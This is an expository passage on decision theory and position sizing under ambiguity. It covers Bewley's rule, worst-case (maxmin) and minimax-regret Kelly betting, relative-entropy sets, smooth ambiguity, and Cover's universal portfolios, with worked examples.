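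Ellsberg answered, with some justification, that the coin changes the problem. B gains from black balls and C from yellow ones, so tossing a coin to choose between them cancels the ambiguity. An ambiguous bet can therefore be worth more combined with another, just as a risky share can be worth more in a diversified portfolio. An investor seldom has such an exact offset. She could toss a coin to decide whether to buy an asset or bet against it, but her average excess return would then be zero whatever the true mean, so she would have no reason to invest.

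Suspicion may explain some of the choices. A player offered $100 for drawing a black ball may wonder whether the organiser put in very few of them. This suspicion is an ordinary belief about the odds, which Savage's theory allows.

Savage admitted in a 1962 letter that there might be "a grain of truth" in Ellsberg's argument, but he knew of no better theory. *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm* (Gilboa and Marinacci, 2011) surveys several theories that economists have since developed for beliefs that a single prior cannot express, though none has become as widely accepted as Savage's once was.

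Whether the common choices are mistakes depends on what the chooser knows. A bettor who has a long record of similar events is wrong to ignore it. But when an investor has little evidence, the postulates require only that if she gives the asset a 62% chance of beating cash, she gives it a 38% chance of not beating cash. They give her no reason to start from 62% instead of 56%, and choosing either number to satisfy them adds nothing to what she knows about the asset.

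### Sets of probabilities and Bewley's rule

Imprecise probability represents a belief by a set of distributions instead of one. For Ellsberg's urn, the set contains every distribution in which red has a chance of 1/3 and black has a chance between 0 and 2/3. The lowest chance of winning a bet in the set determines the most a person would pay for the bet, and the highest determines the least she would sell it for. She does not trade at prices between those two. Moscati reports that Ellsberg showed in his doctoral thesis that such beliefs need not expose anyone to a sure loss.

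In 1986 the economist Truman Bewley proposed staying with the status quo unless every distribution in the set favours a change. An investor who follows this rule may be unable to compare two options, whereas Savage's investor, or one who uses the worst-case rule, can always rank them.

Suppose an investor wants the highest growth rate. The growth curve is symmetric around the Kelly bet, so a higher exposure beats a lower one only if the Kelly bet lies above their midpoint. If the candidate means run from 2% to 6% and the volatility is 20%, the Kelly bets run from 0.5 to 1.5. Under Bewley's rule, she can move from cash to any exposure below 1, because it gives higher growth under every candidate mean. But if she already holds anything from 0.5 to 1.5, she should stay there, because any change would lower growth under at least one candidate mean. Two investors with identical beliefs could hold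 0.5 and 1.5 indefinitely because they started there.

With the 95% interval from the 25-year record, the Kelly bets run from −0.46 to 3.46. An investor in cash and one with an exposure of 3 both stay where they are, because the record alone gives neither a reason to move. The investor in cash would move with a 50% interval for the mean, which runs from 3.3% to 8.7%, or with any other interval whose confidence level is below about 87%. So instead of choosing one number, the investor has to choose how wide to make the set.

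The inertia does protect her from paying for switches that gain her nothing. If she cannot rank exposures of 0.5 and 1.5 and is willing to switch between them, a dealer could charge her a small fee to go from 1.5 to 0.5 and another to go back, leaving her with the same exposure and less money. Under Bewley's rule, she refuses the first switch.

### Reversed plans and unwanted information

*The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) argues that treating Ellsberg's choices as rational leads to behaviour that most economists would call absurd. People who make those choices can let irrelevant sunk costs affect their decisions and can avoid information.

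With the urn, this can happen to a player who judges each bet by its lowest expected payoff. She chooses D over C. Someone then draws the ball, tells her whether it is yellow, and lets her switch. If it is yellow, both bets pay $100. If it is not, D wins only on black, whose chance is now between 0 and 2/3, and C wins only on red, whose chance is now between 1/3 and 1, so she switches to C. She initially chose D even though neither answer could have made her prefer it.

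If she foresees the switch, she will treat hearing the news as equivalent to holding C, which has a lowest expected payoff of $33. Without the news she would keep D, worth $67, so she would pay up to $33 to remain uninformed. Someone with a single probability for each colour would never pay to avoid free information, because she would not want to reverse a good plan.

The player could instead force herself to keep to her plan. But then, after learning that the ball is not yellow, she would bet on red if she had started with a choice between A and B, and on black if she had started with a choice between C and D. The two situations differ only in what a yellow ball would have paid, and yellow is no longer possible. Letting that difference affect her bet is like refusing to sell a share because of the price one paid for it.

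Siniscalchi replies in *Two out of three ain't bad* that these results reflect trade-offs that arise naturally under ambiguity. The player avoids the news because she cannot commit beforehand to keeping D. If she could, hearing it would not harm her. Investors with ordinary beliefs who expect to panic and sell have a similar reason to avoid checking prices every day.

In *Rejoinder*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) credit Bewley, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, all pioneers of the field, with exposing important weaknesses in the Bayesian method. They accept that the method does not explain what makes a belief reasonable or how people should form one. This concedes a lot to Knight and Keynes, but it does not make the alternative rules any more consistent.

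Bewley's rule avoids the reversal in this example. Both before and after the news, some distributions favour red over black and others favour black over red, so a player who holds D keeps it. An investor who uses the worst-case rule can get similar protection by deciding in advance which exposure she will hold after each possible record. She should expect news to sometimes increase her doubts. For example, before she sees the 25 years of returns, every prior centred on zero implies an exposure of zero, and the priors imply different exposures only afterwards.

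### A test for the investor

Without settling this dispute, an investor can find out whether a single probability would be useful to her. She can vary the data window, the model and the way she divides the outcomes, each within reason, and see how much her exposure changes.

Some movement is ordinary estimation error. If she splits the 25 years in half, the two average returns will typically differ by about 6 percentage points even if the process never changed. Averages of 3% and 9%, for example, would give Kelly bets of 0.75 and 2.25. Shrinking the bet deals with this error. Movement from a change of window is more serious if she cannot decide whether the older years still apply, because then she does not know which years to use to calculate the bet before shrinking it.

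The choice of model can matter as much. At a volatility of 20%, Merton's three models of American shares, fitted to the same half century of data, would give Kelly bets of 2.1, 2.6 and 3.0 times the investor's wealth.

How an investor divides the possible outcomes matters most when she has no data and treats each outcome as equally likely. If she lists two outcomes, that the asset beats cash or that it does not, the chance of beating cash is 50%. If returns follow a bell curve, this implies a mean excess return of zero and an exposure of zero. If she instead lists a loss, a gain of up to 10% and a larger gain, the chance of beating cash becomes two thirds. At a volatility of 20%, the mean is then 8.6% and the Kelly bet is 2.15 times her capital. She knows no more about the asset in the second case than in the first, so neither probability is a sound basis for a bet.

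A range of answers may not matter if it is narrow. If the investor holds the middle of the range of Kelly bets, the most growth she can lose is one-eighth of the variance times the square of the range's width. After the 25-year record, priors with a spread of 4% and centres between 0% and 4% give Kelly bets from 0.75 to 1.25. Holding 1 loses her at most 0.13 percentage points of growth a year, so she may as well act as if she had a single probability. For the range from −0.46 to 3.46, the loss could reach 7.7 points a year.

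The chance of a disaster usually fails the test. The next table extends the earlier example of a sudden 70% fall that does not appear in the 25-year record.

| Chance of the fall each year | Chance of a 25-year record without one | Kelly bet |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 1.5 |
| 2% | 60% | 0.76 |
| 5% | 28% | 0.35 |

The record is less than four times as likely under the first row as under the last, but the Kelly bet in the first row is more than four times as large. Even a century without a disaster has a 13% probability if the yearly chance of disaster is 2%, though only 0.6% if the yearly chance is 5%. An investor would need several more centuries of returns from an unchanged process to choose confidently between exposures of 1.5 and 0.76.

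## Sizing for the worst of several distributions

An investor who cannot settle on one probability distribution can still choose an exposure if she can say which distributions she considers plausible. She can follow the worst-case rule, or maxmin, and choose the exposure whose worst result across those distributions is best. The statistician Abraham Wald considered a rule of this kind reasonable when no prior exists or the experimenter does not know it. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, identified the conditions a person's choices must meet for the rule to describe them.

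They weakened one of the usual axioms of expected utility and added another. The weakened axiom requires only that mixing two bets with the same sure payment does not change which one a person prefers. The added axiom holds that if she likes two bets equally, she likes a coin toss between them at least as much, because the toss may cancel some of the ambiguity, as it does with Ellsberg's urn. Someone who satisfies these axioms and a few standard ones behaves as if she had a set of distributions in mind and maximised her lowest expected utility across the set. The axioms do not limit the size of the set. If it contains a single distribution, she maximises expected utility in the ordinary way.

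*Objective and Subjective Rationality* combines the worst-case rule with Bewley's rule, which also uses a set of distributions. A choice is objectively rational if it is at least as good as the alternative under every distribution, which is Bewley's requirement. It is subjectively rational if its worst result across the distributions is at least as good as the alternative's worst result. With candidate means from 2% to 6%, the two investors who stayed at exposures of 0.5 and 1.5 under Bewley's rule would both hold 0.5 under the worst-case rule.

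### From a set of means to an exposure

Suppose the investor in the running example trusts the volatility of 20% but not the estimated mean, so she sizes for the worst mean within one standard error of the estimate, a range of 2% to 10%. If her exposure f is positive, the worst mean is 2%, and her worst-case growth above cash is 2% × f − 4% × f²/2, which peaks at f = 0.5. If f is negative, the worst mean is 10%, and her growth is always below that of cash. She therefore chooses an exposure of 0.5.

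*Ambiguity and Asset Markets* (Epstein and Schneider, 2010) derives the general answer for an investor with logarithmic utility. If every mean in the interval is above zero, she makes the Kelly bet for the lowest mean. If every mean is below zero, she bets against the asset, using the highest mean. If the interval contains zero, she holds none of the asset. In the running example, her exposure is therefore 1.5 minus the number of standard errors she allows for, with a minimum of zero.

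| Means she takes seriously | Lowest mean | Exposure | Growth above cash at the lowest mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| The estimate only | 6% | 1.5 | 4.5% |
| Within 0.5 standard errors | 4% | 1 | 2.0% |
| Within 0.75 standard errors | 3% | 0.75 | 1.1% |
| Within 1 standard error | 2% | 0.5 | 0.5% |
| Within 1.5 standard errors | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| Within 1.96 standard errors (95% interval) | −1.8% | 0 | 0% |

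Lorenzo Garlappi, Raman Uppal and Tan Wang introduced this use of confidence intervals in 2007. Return forecasts from neural networks usually come without a measure of their error, so *The Uncertainty of Machine Learning Predictions in Asset Pricing* (2025) constructs a confidence interval around each forecast and then applies the 2007 method.

With a 95% interval, the investor would need about 43 years of data before she held any of this asset, assuming the average return stayed at 6% and the volatility at 20%. After 100 years, she would hold only 0.52 of her wealth in it. *Robust Portfolio Selection under State-dependent Confidence Set* (2024) includes this learning in the rule, so the interval moves and changes width as returns arrive.

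### Prices at which she neither buys nor sells

An investor who assumes a single distribution of returns almost always wants to hold some of the asset or bet against it. At very small exposures, the harm from fluctuations is negligible relative to the expected return, so a small enough bet in the right direction is always worth making. Ambiguity about the mean removes this reason to make a small bet, because in the worst case it lowers the expected return on every dollar invested, including the first.

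Dow and Werlang (1988), in *Uncertainty aversion and the optimal choice of portfolio*, showed that such an investor has a range of prices at which she neither buys the asset nor sells it short, whereas standard theory predicts only one such price. The range widens as she becomes more averse to uncertainty. Suppose cash pays no interest, the asset costs $100 today, and she estimates that its average value next year will be $106. If she trusts that estimate, she buys below $106 and sells short above it. If she considers every value within one standard error ($4) of it, she buys below $102, sells short above $110 and does nothing in between. With a 95% interval, the range runs from about $98 to $114, which includes today's price, so she stays in cash.

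She will also ignore news. If the estimated mean rises from 6% to 7%, a Kelly investor raises her exposure from 1.5 to 1.75, but an investor with a 95% interval still holds nothing. Epstein and Schneider show that a positive exposure can be just as unresponsive. Suppose an investor believes the mean could be anything from 6% to 10%, and that the variance rises with it, taking the volatility from 20% to about 35%. At an exposure of exactly 1, the extra return offsets the growth lost to extra volatility, so growth is 4% for every mean in the range. Her worst case is high risk if she holds more than 1 and low return if she holds less, so she holds 1. She would still hold 1 if the whole range of means moved up or down by nearly two percentage points.

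### Every distribution close to a reference

An interval of means allows only for errors in the mean. The true distribution might also have fatter tails than she assumed, or more bad years. Borrowing from control engineering, the economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent proposed starting from a reference distribution and considering every distribution within a given relative entropy of it.

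Relative entropy measures how quickly data would expose the reference as wrong. For each possible outcome, one takes the logarithm of its probability under the alternative divided by its probability under the reference, and then averages these logarithms using the alternative's probabilities. If the reference is a coin with a 60% chance of heads and the alternative is a fair coin, the result is

0.5 × log(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.4) = 0.0204 per flip

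After 100 flips of the fair coin, the total would average 2.04, which corresponds to odds of about 8 to 1 in favour of the fair coin. A gambler who allows a relative entropy of 0.005 per flip treats every chance of heads from about 55% to 65% as plausible. Under the worst-case rule, she then stakes 10% of her money on heads instead of 20%.

For two bell curves with the same volatility, the relative entropy per year is the squared difference between their means divided by twice the variance. In the running example, it is 0.02 between means of 6% and 2%, and 0.045 between means of 6% and zero. Even 25 years of returns from an asset with no excess return would typically give odds of only 3 to 1 against the 6% reference.

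With many outcomes and many possible bets, the worst distribution is no longer obvious, and it changes with the bet. In *Distributional Robust Kelly Gambling*, Sun and Boyd (2018) show how to find the bets with the highest worst-case growth rate when the number of outcomes is finite. For any one distribution, the growth rate is a concave function of the stakes, so any local maximum is also the global maximum. The minimum of several concave functions is also concave, so the worst-case growth rate is too. Finding the best bets still requires solving a minimisation, over distributions, inside a maximisation, over stakes. Sun and Boyd replace the minimisation with an equivalent maximisation, its mathematical dual, so that standard software can solve the whole problem at once. They do this for lists of candidate distributions, upper and lower limits on each probability, sets based on relative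 entropy, and several other kinds of set.

One adviser forecasts a mean of 6% with a volatility of 30%, for which the Kelly bet is 0.67. Another forecasts 3% with a volatility of 15%, for which it is 1.33. The second forecast implies less growth at low exposures, and the first implies less at high exposures. The worst-case choice is an exposure of 0.89, where both imply growth of about 1.8% a year. A Bayesian who gave the first adviser a one in three chance of being right would also hold 0.89. The worst-case investor therefore bets as if she had a definite prior, chosen because it is unfavourable.

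Sun and Boyd's example is a race with 20 horses, in which the gambler bets on horses to finish first or second. The ordinary Kelly bets grow her money by 4.3% a race if her probabilities are right, but can shrink it by 2.2% a race if each probability is wrong by up to 26% of its value. The robust bets grow it by 2.2% a race if her probabilities are right and by at least 0.7% if they are off by up to 26%. She gives up about half of her expected growth to avoid a possible loss. Sun and Boyd chose the 26% limit so that ordinary Kelly betting would lose money in the worst case, so the example isn't evidence of how wrong real probabilities tend to be.

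### Doubt as risk aversion, up to a threshold

Aboussalah (2026), in *Model Doubt, Risk Aversion, and the Threshold for Trading*, derives the exact level of doubt at which an investor who uses a relative-entropy set leaves the market. The threshold is the relative entropy of the distribution closest to her reference model under which no traded asset is expected to beat cash. Once her set includes that distribution, every risky position has a worst case no better than cash, so she holds none. Aboussalah proves this for a one-period market with finitely many outcomes and for any investor whose utility is smooth, increasing and risk-averse. Tom, Dick and Harriet, the three investors in Samuelson's letters, would therefore all leave the market at the same level of doubt, even though Tom's exposure is four times Harriet's when neither has any doubt.

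Below the threshold, an investor with logarithmic utility holds exactly what a more risk-averse investor would hold if she had no doubts. Economists measure relative risk aversion on a scale where Tom scores 0.5, Dick 1 and Harriet 2. In a continuously traded market, someone who fully trusts her estimates holds the Kelly bet divided by her score. Let t be the estimated mean divided by its standard error, and z the number of standard errors of doubt. Aboussalah shows that the doubting Kelly investor acts as if her score were

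t/(t − z)

provided that t is larger than z. She therefore holds a fraction 1 − z/t of the Kelly bet, and nothing if t is z or less. This is the single-asset rule of Garlappi and colleagues, rewritten as a form of fractional Kelly. In the running example t is 6%/4% = 1.5. With one standard error of doubt, the score is 1.5/0.5 = 3 and the exposure is 1.5/3 = 0.5, as before. With 0.75 standard errors, the score is 2, so Dick holds what Harriet would hold if she trusted the estimate.

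Aboussalah applies the formula to American shares from July 1926 to September 2026, when the Sharpe ratio was 0.454 and t was 4.54. With doubt covering a 95% interval, a Kelly investor's effective risk aversion is 1.76, and her exposure falls from 2.47 to 1.41. Adjusting for months that depend on one another raises her effective risk aversion to 1.86. A separate calculation, which uses the whole record of monthly returns instead of only their mean and volatility, gives 1.79. Even with a century of data, then, her effective risk aversion is about 1.8, which makes her nearly as cautious as Harriet. With the same Sharpe ratio but 18.66 years of data or fewer, she would hold no shares. This threshold is z² divided by the square of the Sharpe ratio, so it is longer in the running example, at 43 years, because the Sharpe ratio there is lower.

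These figures are estimates. Over the 95% interval for t, the effective risk aversion ranges from 1.43 to 4.15. Using only returns since 1990 raises the effective risk aversion to 2.22, because the shorter record leaves the investor more uncertain. Even so, her exposure rises from 1.41 to 1.75, because shares did better in those years.

The match with risk aversion applies to one market at a time. If the investor gains access to another asset or changes her horizon, the same relative entropy corresponds to a different risk-aversion score. A truly risk-averse investor also never leaves the market entirely while she expects any excess return. Doubt can also produce a range of prices at which the investor won't trade, as in Dow and Werlang. For an option that pays out if American shares fall by more than 5% over a month, an investor whose doubt is below the threshold has a single no-trade price,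 which is 61 cents per $100 of shares in Aboussalah's main case. When her doubt is one and a half times the threshold, she refuses to trade at any price between 45 and 75 cents.

Hansen and Sargent also proposed a gentler version without a fixed set. The investor considers every distribution but subtracts a penalty that grows with its relative entropy, so remote possibilities count for less. For a Kelly investor, a fixed penalty has the same effect as a fixed increase in risk aversion in every market, and her exposure reaches zero only if the expected excess return does. *Path-Space Robust Bayesian Portfolio Selection* (Au, 2026) combines such a penalty with Bayesian learning for an investor trying to reach a target level of wealth. Her position always has the same sign as it would without the penalty, but it is smaller. The difference is greatest when she is far from the target, because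 without the penalty she would bet more the further behind she fell, whereas the penalised position shrinks towards zero.

### How large the set should be

Critics call the worst-case rule paranoid. Epstein and Schneider reply that this confuses the investor's set of distributions with the set of all logically possible ones. The rule does not require her to include a distribution merely because she cannot rule it out. The reply is fair, but it means the decision depends entirely on which set she chooses. In the running example, allowing for one standard error of doubt gives an exposure of 0.5, while allowing for one and a half gives zero, and the axioms give no reason to prefer either amount of doubt.

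Adding a single distribution to the set can also reduce the worst-case exposure to zero. Suppose three advisers forecast mean excess returns of 2%, 4% and 6%, all with a volatility of 20%. The worst-case exposure is 0.5. If the investor adds a fourth adviser's forecast of no excess return, her exposure falls to zero, even if she has little confidence in that adviser. A Bayesian who weighted the first three forecasts equally would have an exposure of 1, and giving the fourth a 5% weight would lower it to 0.95. The worst-case rule doesn't weight distributions by their credibility, so the investor's exposure can depend entirely on the one she finds least credible.

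Statistical rules for choosing the size of the set do not remove the difficulty, because different rules serve different purposes. Aboussalah's figure of 1.79 comes from a set designed to give a lower confidence limit for the best growth rate the investor could achieve. With one risky asset, an investor using this set invests exactly when a standard test rejects the idea that the asset has no excess return. The set is not designed to contain the true distribution. A set that does contain it with 95% confidence must be much larger, because an estimated distribution can be wrong in many more ways than an estimated average. With the century of monthly returns sorted into 41 ranges, Aboussalah's formula for such a set gives a relative entropy of roughly 2.7 times the threshold, so an investor who used it would hold no American shares despite a hundred years of evidence in their favour.

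Even a very large set of this kind can leave out the most important risk. It excludes any distribution that gives some probability to an outcome with zero probability under the reference, because the relative entropy of that distribution is infinite. If the investor uses her 25 actual returns as the reference, the set can include distributions that make the bad years in the record more frequent, but none with a 70% fall that the record does not contain. To account for such a fall, she has to add it to the reference herself.

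When there are several assets, the investor's holdings depend on the shape of the set. Epstein and Schneider consider uncorrelated assets, each with its own interval for the mean, and find that the investor holds only those whose intervals exclude zero. With ten uncorrelated assets like the running example and a 95% interval for each, she would hold none of them. Yet ten such records together are strong evidence that the group beats cash. If she instead uses a single 95% region for all ten means, which excludes the case where all ten are zero, the worst-case rule gives a total exposure of about 1.5. *Portfolio diversification and model uncertainty* (Pham, Wei and Zhou, 2018) also allows for doubt about correlations. In its model, an investor with little confidence in the estimated means holds no risky assets, and an investor with great doubt about the correlation trades only one risky asset.

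Georg Pflug and co-authors showed in 2012, according to Aboussalah, that when investors have no safe asset such as cash, enough ambiguity about the distribution of returns makes equal weights the best portfolio. This gives a theoretical reason for equal weighting, which is also hard to beat on past data. If a safe asset is available, enough ambiguity makes it best to put all the money there instead.

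### What the caution costs

We can compare the worst-case rule with fractional Kelly by averaging its growth over all the 25-year records that a given true mean could produce. The table shows the exposure for a record averaging 6%, and the last column gives the chance that a record leads to an exposure with lower long-run growth than cash.

| Rule | Exposure | True mean 0% | True mean 3% | True mean 6% | True mean 9% | Chance of less growth than cash, true mean 6% |
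|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full estimated Kelly bet | 1.5 | −2.0% | −0.9% | 2.5% | 8.1% | 13% |
| One third of the estimated Kelly bet | 0.5 | −0.2% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 5.4% | 7% |
| Worst case within 1 standard error | 0.5 | −0.3% | 0.1% | 2.1% | 6.7% | 1% |
| Worst case within the 95% interval | 0 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.8% | 3.5% | Under 0.1% |

One standard error of doubt gives the same exposure as a fixed third of the Kelly bet for this record, but not for others. The fixed third earns slightly more on average unless the true mean is high. The worst-case rule with one standard error is much less likely to leave the investor behind cash, because it keeps her out of the market when the record is weak and so rarely has her betting against a good asset. If the true mean is 6%, the 95% version keeps her entirely in cash for about two records in three, and she gives up most of the available growth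 to avoid a loss that one standard error of doubt already makes unlikely.

### Minimising regret instead

The worst-case rule penalizes losses but not missed gains. Savage suggested minimax regret, which penalizes both equally. Regret is the growth an investor could have had if she had known the true distribution, minus the growth she gets. She chooses the exposure that minimizes her largest possible regret.

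In the running example, with one standard error of doubt, the true Kelly bet lies between 0.5 and 2.5. Because the growth curve is symmetric, the midpoint, 1.5, has the smallest maximum regret, 2 percentage points of growth a year. At the worst-case exposure of 0.5, her regret would be 8 points if the true mean were 10%. But if the true mean is 2%, her portfolio at an exposure of 1.5 grows 1.5 points a year more slowly than cash.

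The midpoint stays at 1.5 for any interval centred on the estimate, so minimax regret gives the full estimated Kelly bet however poor the data are. If the investor follows Merton's advice and rules out negative expected excess returns, the 95% interval is no longer centred on the estimate and the bet rises to 1.73, which requires even more borrowing. Minimax regret therefore offers no protection against overestimating the mean.

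Regret also depends on options the investor does not take. Suppose she plans to hold an exposure of 1.5, and her broker then caps exposure at 2. The cap allows her plan, but it lowers the most she could have earned if the true mean were 10%. Underbetting therefore causes less regret, and with one standard error of doubt, the exposure that minimizes her maximum regret falls from 1.5 to 1.44. The worst-case rule would still give 0.5.

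### Weighing the distributions smoothly

The smooth ambiguity model, which Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed in 2005, avoids sudden exits by giving every candidate distribution a probability. The investor calculates her expected utility under each candidate and then averages the results, counting low results more heavily than high ones. The more averse she is to ambiguity, the more heavily she counts the low results. An investor with no such aversion weights the results evenly, as an ordinary Bayesian does, and one with infinite aversion follows the worst-case rule.

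Suppose a Kelly investor's beliefs about the mean follow a bell curve, and her aversion takes a convenient exponential form with strength a. Over one year, her best exposure is

mean/(variance + a × squared spread of her beliefs about the mean)

With a mean of 6% and a spread of 4%, the exposure is 1.5 if a is 0, 0.75 if a is 25, and 0.5 if a is 50. Epstein and Schneider stress that ambiguity adds variance in this formula but lowers the mean under the worst-case rule. In the smooth model, a little of the asset is always worth holding if its average expected excess return is positive, so a forecast with a small probability changes the exposure only slightly.

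The investor also has to supply a number for her aversion to ambiguity. Epstein and Schneider argue that a measurement of it from experiments with urns would not carry over to the stock market. In their example, one ball drawn from a jar of 100 red and blue balls, in unknown proportions, decides whether an urn will contain 75 blue balls out of 100 or only 25. The player then learns that the jar holds at least 40 balls of each colour. A bet on blue from the urn now seems less ambiguous and should be worth more to her. But she thinks the ball from the jar is equally likely to be red or blue both before and after the news, so the probabilities in the model stay the same, and so does the value of the bet. The model can produce the increase only if the news changes her attitude to ambiguity, which is supposed to be fixed.

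## Sizing without any distribution

The worst-case rule and its alternatives start from a list of plausible distributions. An investor who cannot write such a list can still limit how much she can lose or how far she falls behind another strategy. The simplest method is to put half her money in cash and half in the asset, then leave both alone.

Suppose $100,000 in cash would have become $200,000 after 25 years, and $100,000 in the asset would have become $600,000. The equal split ends at $400,000, the average of the two. The average of two amounts is always at least half of the larger one, so she gets at least half of what the better choice would have given her, whatever the returns are. Ending with half as much money after 25 years means a growth rate lower by log(2)/25, so the split reduces her growth by at most 2.8 percentage points a year.

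Cover and Ordentlich (1996), in *Universal Portfolios with Side Information*, point out that the same method works for any number of strategies. If an investor divides her money equally among m advisers, she ends up with at least 1/m of what she would have had if the best adviser had invested all of it. With three advisers over 25 years, her continuously compounded growth rate is at most 4.4 percentage points a year below the best adviser's.

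In the running example, the cost is well below the limit. If the next 25 years repeat the record, money in the asset grows 4% a year faster than cash and ends up 2.7 times as large as the same amount held in cash. The equal split grows about 2.5% a year faster than cash, and its exposure rises from 0.5 to 0.73 as the asset outgrows the cash. If the asset becomes worthless, she still has the half she kept in cash.

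The guarantee is also weak because the better of two fixed choices may itself earn little. Imagine an asset that doubles and halves in alternate years, while cash earns nothing. After 24 years the asset is back where it started, and so is the equal split. An investor who reset her exposure to 0.5 at the start of every year would multiply her money by 1.5 × 0.75 = 1.125 every two years, and end with 4.1 times what she started with.

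### Cover's universal portfolio

An investor who wanted to match the best such mix would need to know in advance which one it was. Cover (1991), in *Universal Portfolios*, found a way to come close without knowing. For cash and one asset, it works like this:

1. The investor imagines one manager for every exposure from 0 to 1, and gives each of them the same tiny share of her money.
2. Each manager restores his own exposure at the start of every period.
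3. She never moves money from one manager to another, so the successful ones come to hold more of it.
4. At the end she adds up what they all have.

She can do this without real managers by holding the average of their exposures herself, weighting each exposure by the wealth it would have produced so far. Her first exposure is therefore 0.5. In the simple version of the running example, where each year brings either +26% or −14% and cash pays nothing, a good first year multiplies the wealth of a manager with exposure b by 1 + 0.26b. The weighted average rises to 0.52 after a good first year and falls to 0.49 after a bad one.

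The method works because growth compounds. In the long run, the managers closest to the best mix have so much more money than the rest that the total grows at nearly the same rate as theirs. Cover also shows that the order of the returns does not affect the final result, so the crash of 1929 would have done no more harm than the same bad days scattered among good ones.

Cover tested the method on pairs of American shares over the 22 years to 1985. Iroquois Brands shares multiplied an investor's money by 8.9 and Kin Ark shares by 4.1. The best constant mix, 55% Iroquois and 45% Kin Ark, multiplied it by 73.6, and the universal portfolio multiplied it by 38.7. But Cover picked these two shares for their volatility. With IBM and Coca-Cola, whose prices moved closely together, the universal portfolio barely beat the shares themselves. All these figures assume daily trading at no cost, and Cover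 suggests a real investor should trade only when the expected benefit exceeds the cost.

### How strong the guarantee is

Cover's original analysis assumed limits on how far prices could move in one period. Cover and Ordentlich removed that assumption and made no others about returns. They proved that for two assets and n periods, the best constant mix chosen in hindsight ends up with at most n + 1 times as much money as the universal portfolio.

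Cover and Ordentlich show that the universal portfolio falls furthest behind the best manager when, every year, the same asset keeps its value and the other becomes worthless. After n years, a manager who keeps a fraction b of his money in the surviving asset has b^n of his original money left. The best manager keeps everything in that asset and loses nothing. The universal portfolio is left with the average of b^n over all the managers, which is 1/(n + 1).

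Over 25 yearly periods, the universal portfolio could therefore end up with only 1/26 of the best mix's wealth, a loss in log growth of log(26)/25, or 13 percentage points a year. Giving more of the starting money to managers near the two extremes lowers the limit to 9.3 points. Ordentlich and Cover (1997) show in *The Cost of Achieving the Best Portfolio in Hindsight* that the best guarantee any strategy could offer still allows a loss of 7.8 points a year.

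| Years | Equal split, against the better of cash and the asset | Universal portfolio, against the best constant mix | Best possible strategy, against the best constant mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9% | 24.0% | 15.4% |
| 25 | 2.8% | 13.0% | 7.8% |
| 50 | 1.4% | 7.9% | 4.5% |
| 100 | 0.7% | 4.6% | 2.6% |
| 400 | 0.2% | 1.5% | 0.8% |

*Largest possible loss of growth a year, with one trade a year*

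These guarantees are too weak to be much use within a normal lifespan. In the running example, the most an investor can gain over cash without borrowing is 4% a year, so the 1991 method would be guaranteed to beat cash only after about 120 years. Trading more often makes the limit worse. Monthly trading over 25 years gives 300 periods and raises the limit to 23% a year.

The growth an investor loses while learning the mean explains much of this. If she estimates it from t years of data, she loses about 1/(2t) a year in growth on average. If she starts with no data and re-estimates every year, those losses add up to about half the logarithm of the number of years, and the best possible guarantee grows at the same rate.

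Real shortfalls are usually far smaller than the theorem allows, because cash and shares do not alternately become worthless. Cover's 22 years contained roughly 5,500 trading days, so the theorem allowed the best mix of Iroquois and Kin Ark to finish with about 5,500 times as much as the universal portfolio, but it finished with only 1.9 times as much. If the running example's record repeats, the universal portfolio grows 2.5% a year faster than cash, 1.5 percentage points less than the best mix without borrowing. Its exposure reaches only 0.58 by the end, and it does almost exactly as well as the equal split that is never rebalanced.

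Ordentlich and Cover give another measure of the typical cost. If prices move continuously with a known, constant volatility, an investor can secure what $1 would have earned in the best mix without borrowing by starting with 1 + √(variance × years/2π) dollars and trading continuously. In the running example that is $1.40, equivalent to giving up 1.3% of growth a year. But this figure assumes a known volatility and no sudden jumps, so it requires knowing part of the distribution.

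Later researchers tried to speed up the learning. In *Adaptive Universal Portfolios*, O'Sullivan and Edelman look for a method with similar properties but faster early growth. In *On-Line Portfolio Selection Using Multiplicative Updates*, Helmbold, Schapire and colleagues (1998) give a different rule for updating the holdings, which achieves almost as much wealth as the best constant mix.

Every guarantee of this kind also depends on the comparison class, the set of strategies with which the investor compares her results. Nobody can promise to keep up with someone who switches each day into whichever asset is about to rise. A constant mix is a reasonable target if returns come from one stable process, since it is then the growth-optimal strategy, but it may be a bad target if the process changes. A more ambitious target is the best pair of mixes, one for years that follow a rise and another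 for years that follow a fall. Cover and Ordentlich's bound then allows her to fall behind that pair by about 21% a year over 25 years.

### A betting rule that needs no odds

A similar method for even-money bets fits in one line. The information theorists Krichevsky and Trofimov published the estimate behind it in 1981, and Orabona and Pál (2016), in *Coin Betting and Parameter-Free Online Learning*, use it to bet on a coin whose flips an opponent may choose. Counting heads as wins and tails as losses, the gambler stakes this fraction of her money on heads:

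(wins − losses)/(rounds so far + 1)

If the result is negative, she bets on tails. This is the Kelly bet if the chance of heads is estimated as (heads + ½)/(rounds + 1), which is slightly closer to one half than the actual share of heads. A gambler who starts with $100 and sees four heads and two tails would bet as follows.

| Round | Wins and losses before it | Stake on heads | Result | Wealth afterwards |
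|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 and 0 | 0 | Heads | $100.00 |
| 2 | 1 and 0 | 1/2 | Heads | $150.00 |
| 3 | 2 and 0 | 2/3 | Tails | $50.00 |
| 4 | 2 and 1 | 1/4 | Heads | $62.50 |
| 5 | 3 and 1 | 2/5 | Tails | $37.50 |
| 6 | 3 and 2 | 1/6 | Heads | $43.75 |

Without assuming a probability, she cuts her stake from two thirds to a quarter after the first loss, and from two fifths to a sixth after the second. Each loss narrows the gap between her wins and losses and adds a round to the denominator, and both changes shrink the bet.

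Orabona and Pál prove that, for every possible sequence, her wealth after T rounds is at least what the best fixed stake would have produced, divided by 2√T. The best fixed stake was one third, which would have turned $100 into $140, so the rule guaranteed her at least $29. She won twice as many flips as she lost, but she ended with less than half her money because she bet heavily on the evidence of one or two flips.

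The rule does better in a longer game. Over Haghani and Dewey's 300 flips with 180 heads, it turns $25 into about $480, regardless of the order of heads and tails. Someone who knew the odds and bet a constant 20% would end with $10,504. The rule makes much less, but its result is good for someone who was told nothing about the coin.

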